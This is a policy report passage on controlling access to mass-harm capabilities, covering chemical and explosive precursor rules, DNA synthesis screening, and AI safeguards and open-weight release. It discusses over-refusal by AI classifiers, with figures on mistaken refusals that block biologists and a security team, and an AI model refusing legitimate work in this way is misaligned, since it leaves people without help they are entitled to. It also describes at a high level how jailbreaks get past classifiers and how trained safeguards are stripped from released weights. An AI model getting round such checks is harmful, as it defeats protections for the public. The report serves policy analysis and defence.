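Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that each person give weight to what the others think, by discussing the matter, taking a vote, or treating everyone else's silence as evidence against publishing. Giving everyone a veto instead would be a mistake. If publication would do as much good as it did harm in the table, eleven people with vetoes would block it 85 per cent of the time.

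The physicists' committee of 1940 was a remedy of this kind, but such arrangements work only among people who know about each other and are willing to cooperate. A scientist who believes nobody else has made the discovery has no one to consult, and someone who wants to cause harm won't abide by the vote. The Paris papers alerted people in Britain and America as well as in Germany, so it is hard to say whether publishing them was a mistake, and therefore whether the decision is an example of the curse.

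### Ingredients for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and has 193 member states. It sorts the chemicals it regulates most closely into three lists by how much ordinary industry needs them. The first contains nerve agents and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use. A country may hold no more than a tonne of these in total, and only for research, medicine or protection. The second contains ingredients with limited commercial uses, and the third contains chemicals that industry makes in large quantities.

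Companies that make or handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical must report it to their own government. The government passes the figures to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which sends inspectors to check plants against their declarations. Export rules are strictest for the list of the most dangerous chemicals. Plants that handle small amounts don't have to report, and neither do most users of unlisted chemicals, but the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids anyone from making any poison into a weapon.

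The Chemical Weapons Convention has succeeded against declared state arsenals. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents they had declared. There is less evidence about how well it works against small groups. Aum Shinrikyo bought its sarin ingredients through companies it controlled, which shows the need for controls, but it did so before the convention took effect, so the case can't test whether they work. Islamic State later made mustard agent while it held territory in Iraq and Syria, where no inspector could go. The convention's lists of controlled chemicals also lag behind events. Members added the Novichok nerve agents only in 2019, the year after attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury.

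### Ingredients for explosives

Home-made explosives are harder to control because some of their ingredients are in products that people use for cleaning, gardening or hobbies. European Union Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, bans members of the public from buying, owning or using certain chemicals above a set concentration, but lets them buy weaker products freely. Member states can license people to have somewhat stronger versions of a few of these chemicals, but must first consider whether the applicant has a real need, whether something weaker would do, how the applicant will store the chemical, and any criminal record.

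Professional users are exempt from the ban, but a shop that supplies a restricted chemical to a business must check the buyer's identity, line of work and intended use, and keep the record for 18 months. Sellers must also report suspicious transactions, large losses and thefts to the authorities within 24 hours, both for these chemicals and for a longer list that anyone may buy. Online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions too.

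The previous version of the law, from 2013, let member states keep a register for some chemicals instead of requiring a licence. This was close to Mill's proposal for poisons. The current version dropped that option and kept licences, which let the authorities refuse a buyer before the sale.

According to the regulation's preamble, the earlier law helped reduce the threat, but bombings are too rare, and depend on too many other things, for anyone to measure its effect with confidence. There is better data on drugs. In 1995 the American authorities shut down two large suppliers of the ingredients for methamphetamine, and the economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia studied the effects in California. The drug's price tripled, its purity fell from 90 per cent to 20 per cent, and related hospital admissions halved. But the price was back to normal within four months, and purity and admissions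 had nearly recovered within eighteen. This shows that cutting off ingredients can work, but the effect was brief because a profitable industry had a strong incentive to find new suppliers. A lone bomber has no such industry behind him, so the effect on bombings could last longer, though nobody has shown that it does.

### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories often order custom-made DNA from specialist companies. Before filling an order, a company can compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. As ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains, it then fills, delays or rejects the order. If someone ordered the published sequence for a smallpox protein, for example, a company that screens should recognize it.

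Screening began as a voluntary practice. According to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, leading manufacturers formed a consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common protocol. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how the American government moved from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a requirement tied to research funding. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, scientists with federal life-science grants had to buy only from companies that followed the rules. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

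The replacement came 15 months late, on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from a non-profit organization that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out how it works:

- Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them from certified suppliers.
- A supplier must verify its customers, keep records for at least eight years, and run every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA and RNA) through approved screening software.
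- The National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST, approves the software, maintains the list of dangerous sequences, and tests suppliers with mock attacks.
- Screeners report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers report concerns they can't resolve.

A researcher who violates the policy can lose current funding and up to five years of eligibility, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals remain exempt. Many suppliers may screen everyone because they serve both covered and exempt customers, but a supplier with only exempt customers has little reason to pay for screening.

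Scientists gave the policy a qualified welcome. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays their comments from interviews in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder, but found some of its key wording vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that there are other ways to obtain or alter a pathogen. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, already worked with anthrax. Synthetic DNA is therefore a less complete chokepoint than plutonium, and controls on existing laboratory stocks have to cover the other routes.

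Congress could extend screening to all companies selling to American customers by passing the proposed Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would also require audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and by DNA manufacturers. Screening would cost the AI companies almost nothing. The manufacturers would have to pay for it, but their support makes sense if rivals that don't screen are undercutting them.

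The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, published in October 2024, covers everyone who buys or sells synthetic DNA in the country. Its scope is wider than the American policy's, but a UK government policy paper describes it as voluntary. In August 2026, ministers were considering a law that would make suppliers check their customers and report warning signs, according to unnamed sources in The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

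The European Commission proposed binding screening requirements in December 2025 as part of a European Biotech Act. The act becomes law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares such a law with voluntary guidance, as in Britain, and with conditions on public funding and procurement, as in the United States.

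### How well screening works

The evidence for screening comes mostly from software tests and economic models, since there are no attacks to count. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that researchers in 2025 found that screening software missed some AI-redesigned proteins in computer tests. Companies released fixes before the researchers published. The episode shows that screening programs need regular updates, much like antivirus software, although the researchers did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous.

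*Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites a British estimate that every £1 spent on screening brings about £3.50 in security benefits. That estimate is no more reliable than the assumed chance of an attack. If the benefit is proportional to that chance, the return would be £35 if the true chance were ten times higher and 35p if it were ten times lower.

Coverage is the other difficulty, because an attacker needs only one company to fill the order. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of the funder Sentinel Bio, which wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90 per cent applies to those that screen, about 72 per cent of all suppliers would stop a dangerous order. An attacker who could keep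 trying suppliers at random would soon succeed. But if the police had an even chance of catching the attacker after each refusal, before the next attempt, the attacker would eventually succeed only about 44 per cent of the time. Reporting refused orders may therefore do as much good as refusing them. Monrad and colleagues also want suppliers' disclosures to leave attackers unsure which companies would let an order through.

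The market is also international. ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's suppliers at about 34 per cent and argues that customers could turn to more permissive countries if America alone had strict rules. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that the size of the American market could partly solve this problem, because many foreign companies that have to screen in order to sell there may find it simpler to screen everywhere. This would not affect companies that sell only in their own countries.

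### A service or a machine

Bostrom proposes limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies that would supply it as a service. Legitimate researchers would still get their DNA, and inspectors would have only a few companies to watch. But with so few suppliers, prices could rise, delays at one company could hold up research across the world, and a thief who broke into one company's records would learn what many laboratories were working on.

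Benchtop synthesizers work against this plan because they let customers make DNA in their own laboratories. A supplier can examine each order for DNA, but after selling a synthesizer it may not see what the customer makes. AI developers face much the same problem when users download a model instead of using a hosted one. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*, written before the new American policy, concluded that neither national nor international rules dealt adequately with the danger from benchtop synthesizers.

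A benchtop synthesizer can work somewhat like a synthesis service if its jobs need outside approval. Under the American policy, as NTI describes it, the machine must not run any job that an approved screener hasn't authorized, and may work offline only within limits that NIST has verified. Laboratories keep the speed and privacy of having their own machine, and the screener still sees each job. But the rule covers only new machines. According to 王, the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many older ones already in use.

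## Controlling access to AI models

The provider of a hosted AI model can check every request, much as an approved screener checks requests to a new DNA synthesizer. Providers usually combine several safeguards, each of which stops different people and burdens different honest users.

### What the model knows and what it refuses

A developer can begin by removing text on hazardous subjects from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained language models from scratch with and without text about biological threats. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training. The filtered models knew little about biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. But the models could still use the filtered information when the researchers put it in the prompt.

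Filtering therefore works better against novices, who don't know what to look up, than against specialists who already have the relevant papers. Legitimate biologists lose the most, because their work overlaps with the removed text and the developer can't restore the knowledge for vetted customers without training the model further. Filters are also imprecise. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, a filter lowered a small model's score on questions about weapons of mass destruction from 33.7 per cent to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would have scored 25 per cent, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over chance. Cybersecurity is probably harder to filter than biology, since much of what a hacker needs to know is ordinary programming.

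Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. This stops people who ask once and give up, including some who are acting on impulse, but it is much weaker against people who use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. Even at the 91.5 per cent refusal rate that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra, someone who made ten independent attempts would have about a 59 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, because a trick that works once tends to keep working. Refusals only slow a persistent attacker unless the provider also reacts to failed attempts.

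### Classifiers

A classifier is a separate program that scans what users ask, what the model answers, or both, and blocks exchanges it flags as dangerous. Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known test in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They tested a Claude model with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. When the model had only its trained refusals, 86 per cent of the attempts succeeded, and adding classifiers reduced this to 4.4 per cent. The classifiers also refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary users' requests and increased computing costs by 23.7 per cent.

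People did better than the machine-written prompts. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version, and 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly any question. So classifiers stop most people who try, but a few skilled and patient ones still get through. If they publish their method, anyone can use it until the provider fixes the weakness.

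In January 2026 Anthropic reported that a newer system refused only 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic, or 5,000 in every ten million requests, and needed far less computing power. Even at that rate, a few professions can face many mistaken refusals. If 10,000 of those ten million requests came from biologists and all the mistaken refusals fell on them, half of their requests would fail. A provider that publishes only the overall rate therefore leaves out the rate for each profession, which matters most to the people its classifiers affect. Mistaken refusals of this kind kept Hugging Face's security team from using Claude during an attack.

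### Accounts and identities

A classifier that checks one exchange at a time can miss a dangerous project if each step looks ordinary. A provider that monitors whole accounts can notice the pattern and close the account, and can also act when the model repeatedly refuses a user's requests. Monitoring works best against people who need many sessions and does little against someone who needs only one good answer. It also takes some privacy from customers who have done nothing suspicious.

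Most flagged conversations will be harmless because harmful use is so rare. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, and that Anthropic's system for assessing conversations finds 78 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Out of a million conversations, the system would flag about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. A provider that automatically closed every flagged account would punish more than 1,000 innocent customers for each guilty one. The flags are useful only for choosing which conversations to examine more closely.

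Closing an account achieves little if its owner can open another within minutes. Identity checks make that harder and give the police a name to investigate. They deter people who fear being caught, but they also exclude people without suitable documents and discourage honest users who don't trust the company with theirs. A check on the paying customer may also miss the actual user. The scientists who used Claude in countries Anthropic doesn't serve did so through a platform, so they were not Anthropic's direct customers.

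In June 2026, a US directive required a licence for any foreign person to access Anthropic's two most advanced models, even inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone, including Americans. The government later lifted the restrictions, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*.

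### Mythos Preview and Astra

Tiered access means that a provider gives stronger or less filtered capabilities only to users it has identified and vetted. The two main examples of 2026 set the boundaries between tiers in different places.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but did not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company wanted defenders to repair such flaws before other developers had models that could find them. It also said it needed better safeguards before offering models this powerful to everyone. By June it was selling Fable 5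 for general use.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly but limited its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Since February, OpenAI had been running a programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in which people who do defensive work can prove their identity to get fewer refusals.

OpenAI's approach restricts ordinary users much less. Someone who wanted help with chemistry or accounting could not use Mythos Preview but could use nearly all of Astra. But Astra's most dangerous abilities are in a model open to the public, behind safeguards that some jailbreaks can bypass. To use Mythos Preview, an attacker first had to get into an approved organization's account. Even so, Bloomberg reported in April that a few people had reached the model without permission through a contractor's systems, and Anthropic said it was investigating.

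Both companies also had to choose whom to trust, and Anthropic's first partners were mostly large American firms. A small hospital without access still benefits when Microsoft fixes flaws in Windows, but nobody is likely to use the model on software that only the hospital runs. That is a good reason to extend access gradually to smaller defenders, although each extension adds people who could misuse the model or lose control of an account.

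### Why an open release is final

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, none of these controls applies to the copies people download. The classifiers and account records stay on the developer's computers, and whoever downloads the model decides whether to use anything similar. Only changes to the model itself, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, come with the download. Trained refusals offer little protection, since RAND found them easy and cheap to remove.

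The developer can't take the model back either. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. After its release, people discovered that it could produce sexual abuse images of children. The model was eventually removed from its official page, but copies kept circulating. A developer could have taken a hosted model with the same fault offline within hours.

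For this reason, a developer has to alter an open-weight model as an attacker might, then test the result. OpenAI did something close to this before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The altered model still performed worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was itself below the company's High threshold, and OpenAI took this as support for release. However, the test could only show what one team could do with the methods of that summer, and the weights will still be available when people have better methods.

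### Options before release

**Withholding the weights** keeps all the provider's controls in place, as long as nobody steals the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND, identifies 38 ways an attacker might steal them. Even without the weights, rivals can copy some of a hosted model's abilities by training on its answers. Withholding the weights also disadvantages researchers who want to study the model and users who can't send their data to another company.

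**Releasing late** gives defenders time to prepare. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019. It published a small version in February and the full version in November, after reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. According to Ding and Anderson, the Chinese developer Z.AI carried out security reviews and warned organizations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing GLM-5.3 in August 2026. This seems a sensible use of a delay, since the warnings let defenders fix some of the flaws that attackers could have used the model to find.

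**Removing dangerous capabilities first** is the most promising technical option for biology. O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of their models' training data, then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models on about 300 million tokens of such text. The filtering held up more than ten times as well as earlier safeguards added after training. But the models had only 6.9 billion parameters, and an attacker can still supply the missing information in the prompt. Removal is also less useful against an expert who already knows what the model lacks. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that leaving hacking material out of training was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but could not eliminate the risk.

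**Making safeguards harder to remove** has a weaker record. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues reported in 2024 that they had trained models to keep their safeguards through extensive retraining. Later that year, Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and colleagues found that modest changes to the retraining could defeat this defence and others. They warned that tests of durability can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is. An attacker needs only one method of removal that the developer failed to anticipate, and can practise in private for as long as necessary.

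**Licensing release** can mean two things. A developer can give the weights only to people who accept certain terms, but an attacker will ignore the terms, and one dishonest recipient is enough to spread the weights. When Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, someone posted the weights on a public forum within about a week. A government can also require developers to get a licence before publishing weights. That could stop a dangerous release before any copies exist, but in the United States it would raise the unsettled question of whether weights are protected speech.

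Developers can also combine these options. A developer could filter the training data, host the model for six months to see how people misuse it, and then publish the weights if the results were reassuring. Filtering makes more sense for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because an open-weight developer has few other controls.

### China's draft export rules

Chinese companies have published many of the strongest open-weight models, so their decisions and their government's strongly affect how far dangerous capabilities spread. On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of controlled exports. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exports of 14 would be banned outright and exports of the other 26 would need a licence. Companies had to start registering exports of all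 40 immediately, while the ministries collected comments for a month.

The proposed bans cover AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. They also cover core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, according to KSL. The commerce ministry's explanation resembles this report's concern about individuals causing mass harm. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes a spokesperson who cited AI that writes and modifies malicious code by itself and said non-state actors who acquired such technology could threaten "the shared security of humanity".

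Companies would need a licence to export the weights of a large model that met any one of three conditions:

- its training used at least 10^26 basic calculations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, use or safety.

ChinaTalk reported that, as of 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to have met the first condition, and the largest training runs had used about a fifth of the required computing. Four models met the second, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. None of the conditions directly measures danger, so a model could qualify because it is popular, while a smaller one trained for hacking might not. ChinaTalk thinks this part of the draft exists mainly to protect intellectual property, and points out that developers could design models just under the two-trillion limit.

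The draft also restricts open release less than it first appears to. It doesn't cover technology that is already public, and the ministry says open-source projects can get automatic licences, which let an export go ahead once the company has registered it. The government would learn about releases without necessarily stopping them. The exemption for public technology could encourage companies to publish large models before the rules take effect. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models*, notes that people have predicted a crackdown since January 2025, yet the releases have continued, and in July President Xi Jinping called for more openness. But Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, warn that the government's support for open-weight models may not last.

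### Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek

Alibaba decided to withhold its newest Qwen weights, and Tencent and Moonshot weakened the hacking functions in Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, before the rules were final. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological abilities, would become strong enough to do real harm. Ding and Anderson link the changes to the government's proposal, so the companies may have acted partly to avoid trouble with regulators. Neither Tencent nor Moonshot has published figures for how much hacking ability remains or how easily a user could restore it.

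DeepSeek went further by writing down when it would not publish weights. On 3 December 2026, it posted a summary of a policy that covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. The company sorts each new model into one of three levels for each risk.

| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
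| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Routine assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Analysis against "red lines", measures to reduce the risk, and approval; DeepSeek also considers releasing in stages |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | No publication unless the analysis shows a sufficient margin of safety below the red lines |

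Classification by area is useful because a model can trail its rivals overall and still be unusually good at something dangerous, as Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) points out. DeepSeek also decides on downloads separately from access through its website or programming interface. If it may publish a model, it tests the model without its hosted service's safeguards, because people who download the model won't have them. If an L3 model fails, DeepSeek can delay it, substitute another version or limit some of its abilities, according to Inc. Russia.

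The red lines come from a framework by the safety organization Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), the analysis considers where people would use the model, who might misuse it and what they could do with it. An ethics committee of at least seven people from the company's teams oversees the policy and can invite outside experts.

This is a change for a company known for publishing its models. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies with published policies for dangerous capabilities, none of them Chinese. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety tests for only 3.6 per cent (about 31) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

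But the policy's status is uncertain. On 4 December, a day after it was published, 观察者网 noticed that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website. The policy also requires DeepSeek to document the evidence for a margin of safety internally, so only DeepSeek would see it.

The levels also depend on what other companies do. On a hypothetical scale of hacking ability, the strongest open-weight model scores 60, the frontier is at 80 and the red line is at 70. A new DeepSeek model that scored 74 would be L2, and the red-line analysis should stop its release. If a careless rival then published a model that scored 75, the same DeepSeek model would fall to L1 and need only a routine assessment. Its release might give few more people this hacking ability, since anybody could already download the rival's model. But if every company used this rule, one careless release would relax the standard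 for all. CNAS (2026) argues for judging Chinese models by what they can do, and not just by how far behind they are. Applying the red lines at every level would follow the same approach and fix this weakness.

The strictest level may also rarely apply. Open-weight models have recently been a few months behind the best closed ones, so a typical DeepSeek flagship would be L2 in most areas. The L2 approvals may therefore be the most important decisions.

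### What export controls can reach

Export controls restrict what crosses a border, and US controls also cover transfers to some foreigners inside the country. How well they work on AI depends on what stage the model has reached.

| Point of control | Can export controls reach it? | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced chips | Yes | Developers can learn to do more with less computing |
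| Unpublished weights | Yes | Theft, and copying through the model's answers |
| Access to a hosted model | Partly | The provider has to know who and where its users are |
| Published weights | No | Copies already exist in many countries |
| Misuse by a country's own citizens | No | Nothing has to cross a border |

The most advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to fissile material, because only a few companies can make them. FDD (2025), an American think tank that favours strict controls, argues that denying China chips, advanced memory and technical know-how delays its models and raises their cost. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power, but points out that DeepSeek still developed highly competitive models, partly because more efficient methods can make up for weaker hardware.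 Chip controls act on developers, so they reduce the number of individuals capable of mass harm only indirectly, by delaying the models those individuals might use.

Unpublished weights are easier to control than published ones because others can get them only if the developer sends them or somebody steals them. An American rule of January 2025 required licences for exporting the weights of certain closed models but exempted published ones, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains. The government withdrew the rule that May. China's draft makes a similar exception for technology already public. Both exceptions reflect the fact that export licences can't stop the spread of files that anyone can already copy.

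A government could instead apply export controls to a model before its developer publishes it. Just Security objects that developers would then have to check who their customers are, which would end open access, and that the controls would do little about misuse at home. Both objections are right, but if a model could help novices start an epidemic, ending open access to it would be the purpose of the controls, and the government would have to show that the danger was large enough to justify them. The second objection is more serious, because a licence that let a company publish a model at home but not abroad would be almost meaningless on the internet. Export law is therefore a poor substitute for a domestic rule on which models people may publish.

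Very broad controls could also backfire. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* warns that they may push developers and users towards more permissive countries and leave the government knowing less about where models go. For a hosted model, that would mean losing the records and filters that make it safer than a downloadable one.

### When other developers still release

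A would-be attacker needs only one sufficiently capable model. If one company withholds its weights and another publishes an equally dangerous model the next day, withholding hardly reduces the number of people who can cause mass harm. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, because the developer most willing to publish decides for everyone. *Red Lines* (2026), a CNAS report, counts at least seven Chinese developers that publish capable models.

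A simple model shows how long some developers could delay the first release by withholding their work. Suppose seven developers will each reach the same dangerous level of ability at a random time during the coming year, and each publishes immediately unless it has decided to withhold. If *n* of them publish, the first release comes after 1/(*n* + 1) years on average.

| Developers that publish | Average wait for the first release | Extra delay compared with seven |
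| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 1.5 months | None |
| 6 | 1.7 months | About a week |
| 3 | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 4.5 months |
| 0 | No release | Indefinite |

Restraint by only one of the seven companies gains about a week on average. Each further company that joins adds more than the one before, so an agreement achieves little unless nearly every capable developer takes part. A company might reasonably refuse to go first, since it would lose customers while adding almost no safety.

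The averages understate what the leading developer can do. A company six months ahead of every rival that publishes can, on its own, delay the release of its model's capabilities by six months. A company in the middle of the field would prevent no harm by withholding a model no better than one already available.

When a leading developer restricts access to its model, it can also slow its rivals, because they can't easily train their own models on its answers. Keeping Mythos Preview from the public may therefore have delayed similar open-weight models as well as preventing direct misuse. Nobody has measured this effect, and rivals can also make progress through their own research.

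National restrictions have the same weakness on a larger scale. If the United States stopped its companies from publishing strong models, Chinese ones would remain available, and vice versa. But American and Chinese models made up more than three quarters of recent downloads on Hugging Face, so a common rule in the two countries would cover most of the market, at least until developers elsewhere caught up. The two governments have begun to discuss AI safety, but a shared threshold for publishing models would be hard to negotiate because China gains influence from its open models and American companies disagree about whether any limit is justified.

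Restrictions can also apply to companies that run other people's models. A model with two trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte even when compressed, far more than an ordinary computer's memory can hold, so most people who use one rely on a cloud service. That service could check identities and filter requests just as the developer would. One American proposal would make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare. A liability rule based on dangerous capabilities would be better targeted than one based on nationality, since it would leave harmless Chinese models alone and also cover dangerous American ones.

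Such checks would reach many casual users but few determined ones, who could rent bare servers or buy the hardware. They would also miss small models. On 4 December, the day after DeepSeek's policy appeared, TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) ran alongside news that Alibaba had published Qwen4-35B-A3B. If "35B" means 35 billion parameters, as it usually does in model names, a good home computer can run it. Small models are much weaker than flagship models released the same month, but they keep improving, so a capability that now requires a rented data centre may later run on a laptop.

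## Screening, deterrence and surveillance

Once anyone can find a dangerous method or download a model that explains it, a government can no longer control who has the capability. It can still threaten punishment, try to change what potential attackers want, keep some of them out of certain jobs, or watch them closely enough to stop an attack.

### Punishment and persuasion

Punishment deters people who expect to lose more from getting caught than they gain from the crime. Criminologists generally find that the chance of getting caught matters more than the length of the sentence. Neither matters to someone who expects to die in the attack and accepts it. Bostrom therefore thinks that for a sufficiently destructive technology, deterrence would not be enough even if the police were certain to catch every attacker.

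Many attackers want to avoid getting caught. An extortionist has to stay free to spend the money. Theodore Kaczynski hid from the FBI, and whoever sent the anthrax letters did so anonymously. Such people might give up if they thought investigators would identify them, but the anthrax case does little to convince them of that, because the FBI took about seven years to settle on Bruce Ivins.

Deterrence can also work on an attacker's helpers. A leader who wants to die may still need a chemist, a supplier or a friendly government, all with something to lose. As a technology gets easier to use, an attacker needs fewer helpers, so fewer people are left to deter.

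Even people who are willing to die may care what happens afterwards. The economists Efraim Benmelech, Claude Berrebi and Esteban Klor studied Israel's demolition of the family homes of Palestinian suicide bombers. Suicide attacks fell soon after these demolitions, though the effect faded. Attacks rose after Israel demolished houses because of their location rather than anything their occupants had done. The policy punishes relatives who may be innocent, which would be hard to defend even if it worked better. It would also not deter someone who wanted everyone dead, including their own relatives.

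Threats can also bring an attack forward, because a group that has a weapon and expects arrest may use the weapon while it still can. Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo subway when it expected a police raid, apparently to disrupt the investigation.

Changing people's motives is a weak remedy because, if one willing person anywhere in the world is enough to cause a catastrophe, persuading most of the others doesn't prevent it. Bostrom calls the people willing to cause one the "apocalyptic residual", and estimates that halving their number would remove perhaps 5 or 10 per cent of the risk. He can't imagine eliminating the group without re-engineering human nature worldwide, but he thinks a slightly kinder population might help indirectly by cooperating better and supporting stronger safeguards. Treating people in a mental health crisis is also worthwhile whether or not it prevents an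 attack, and unlike most measures in this field, it imposes no burden on anyone else.

### Checking people before they get access

Screening works where a would-be attacker has to ask somebody for access. A background check covers a person's past and is usually repeated every few years. A personnel reliability programme also monitors the person for changes after they start work.

The US Federal Select Agent Program regulates laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax and ricin. According to its *Security Risk Assessments*, a fundamental aim is to keep these materials from people who might intend to misuse them. The FBI searches electronic records for anything that legally disqualifies an applicant, such as a serious criminal conviction or unlawful drug use.

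At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval from the Federal Select Agent Program. During the year the programme granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and refused 18 people, or about 0.4 per cent. The most common reason, in seven cases, was that the applicant was in the United States unlawfully. In 2023, the programme refused 17 people.

These figures don't show whether any of the people refused wanted to hurt anyone. A low refusal rate could mean that unsuitable people don't apply because they know about the check, or that checking official records reveals little about people's intentions. The absence of a known attack by an approved person is also weak evidence that screening works. If about 9,000 people had access throughout the 21 years after the programme began in 2003, that makes about 190,000 person-years. Even at one attempt per million person-years, the top of the range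 the evidence allows, we would expect only about 0.2 attempts without screening.

Ivins's case shows what a records check can miss. He had worked at an army laboratory since 1980, and a search for convictions would probably have cleared him. A panel led by the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff reviewed his medical records after his death and concluded in 2011 that his history should have disqualified him from working with anthrax. The information was available, but nobody responsible for his access had followed it up. American laboratories that handle the most dangerous agents must now assess people's suitability before giving them access and keep assessing it afterwards.

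The US armed forces have done this for nuclear weapons since the 1960s. Their Personnel Reliability Program covers the people who guard, maintain or can launch the weapons. Officers review each person's medical and service records, and colleagues are supposed to report signs of trouble such as heavy drinking or severe stress. A commander can suspend someone's access immediately. The programme removed roughly 3 to 5 per cent of its members a year in the 1970s and 1980s, according to figures collected by the physician Herbert Abrams. Most of them were unreliable rather than intent on killing, and many were removed for drug or alcohol abuse. The laboratories' records check refuses a far smaller share of people, which suggests that continued observation reveals problems that records don't.

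Such a programme depends on people reporting themselves and one another, but admitting to a problem can end a career. In 2014 the US Air Force suspended about 90 missile officers at one base over cheating in proficiency tests. All were in the reliability programme, and their colleagues had not reported the cheating.

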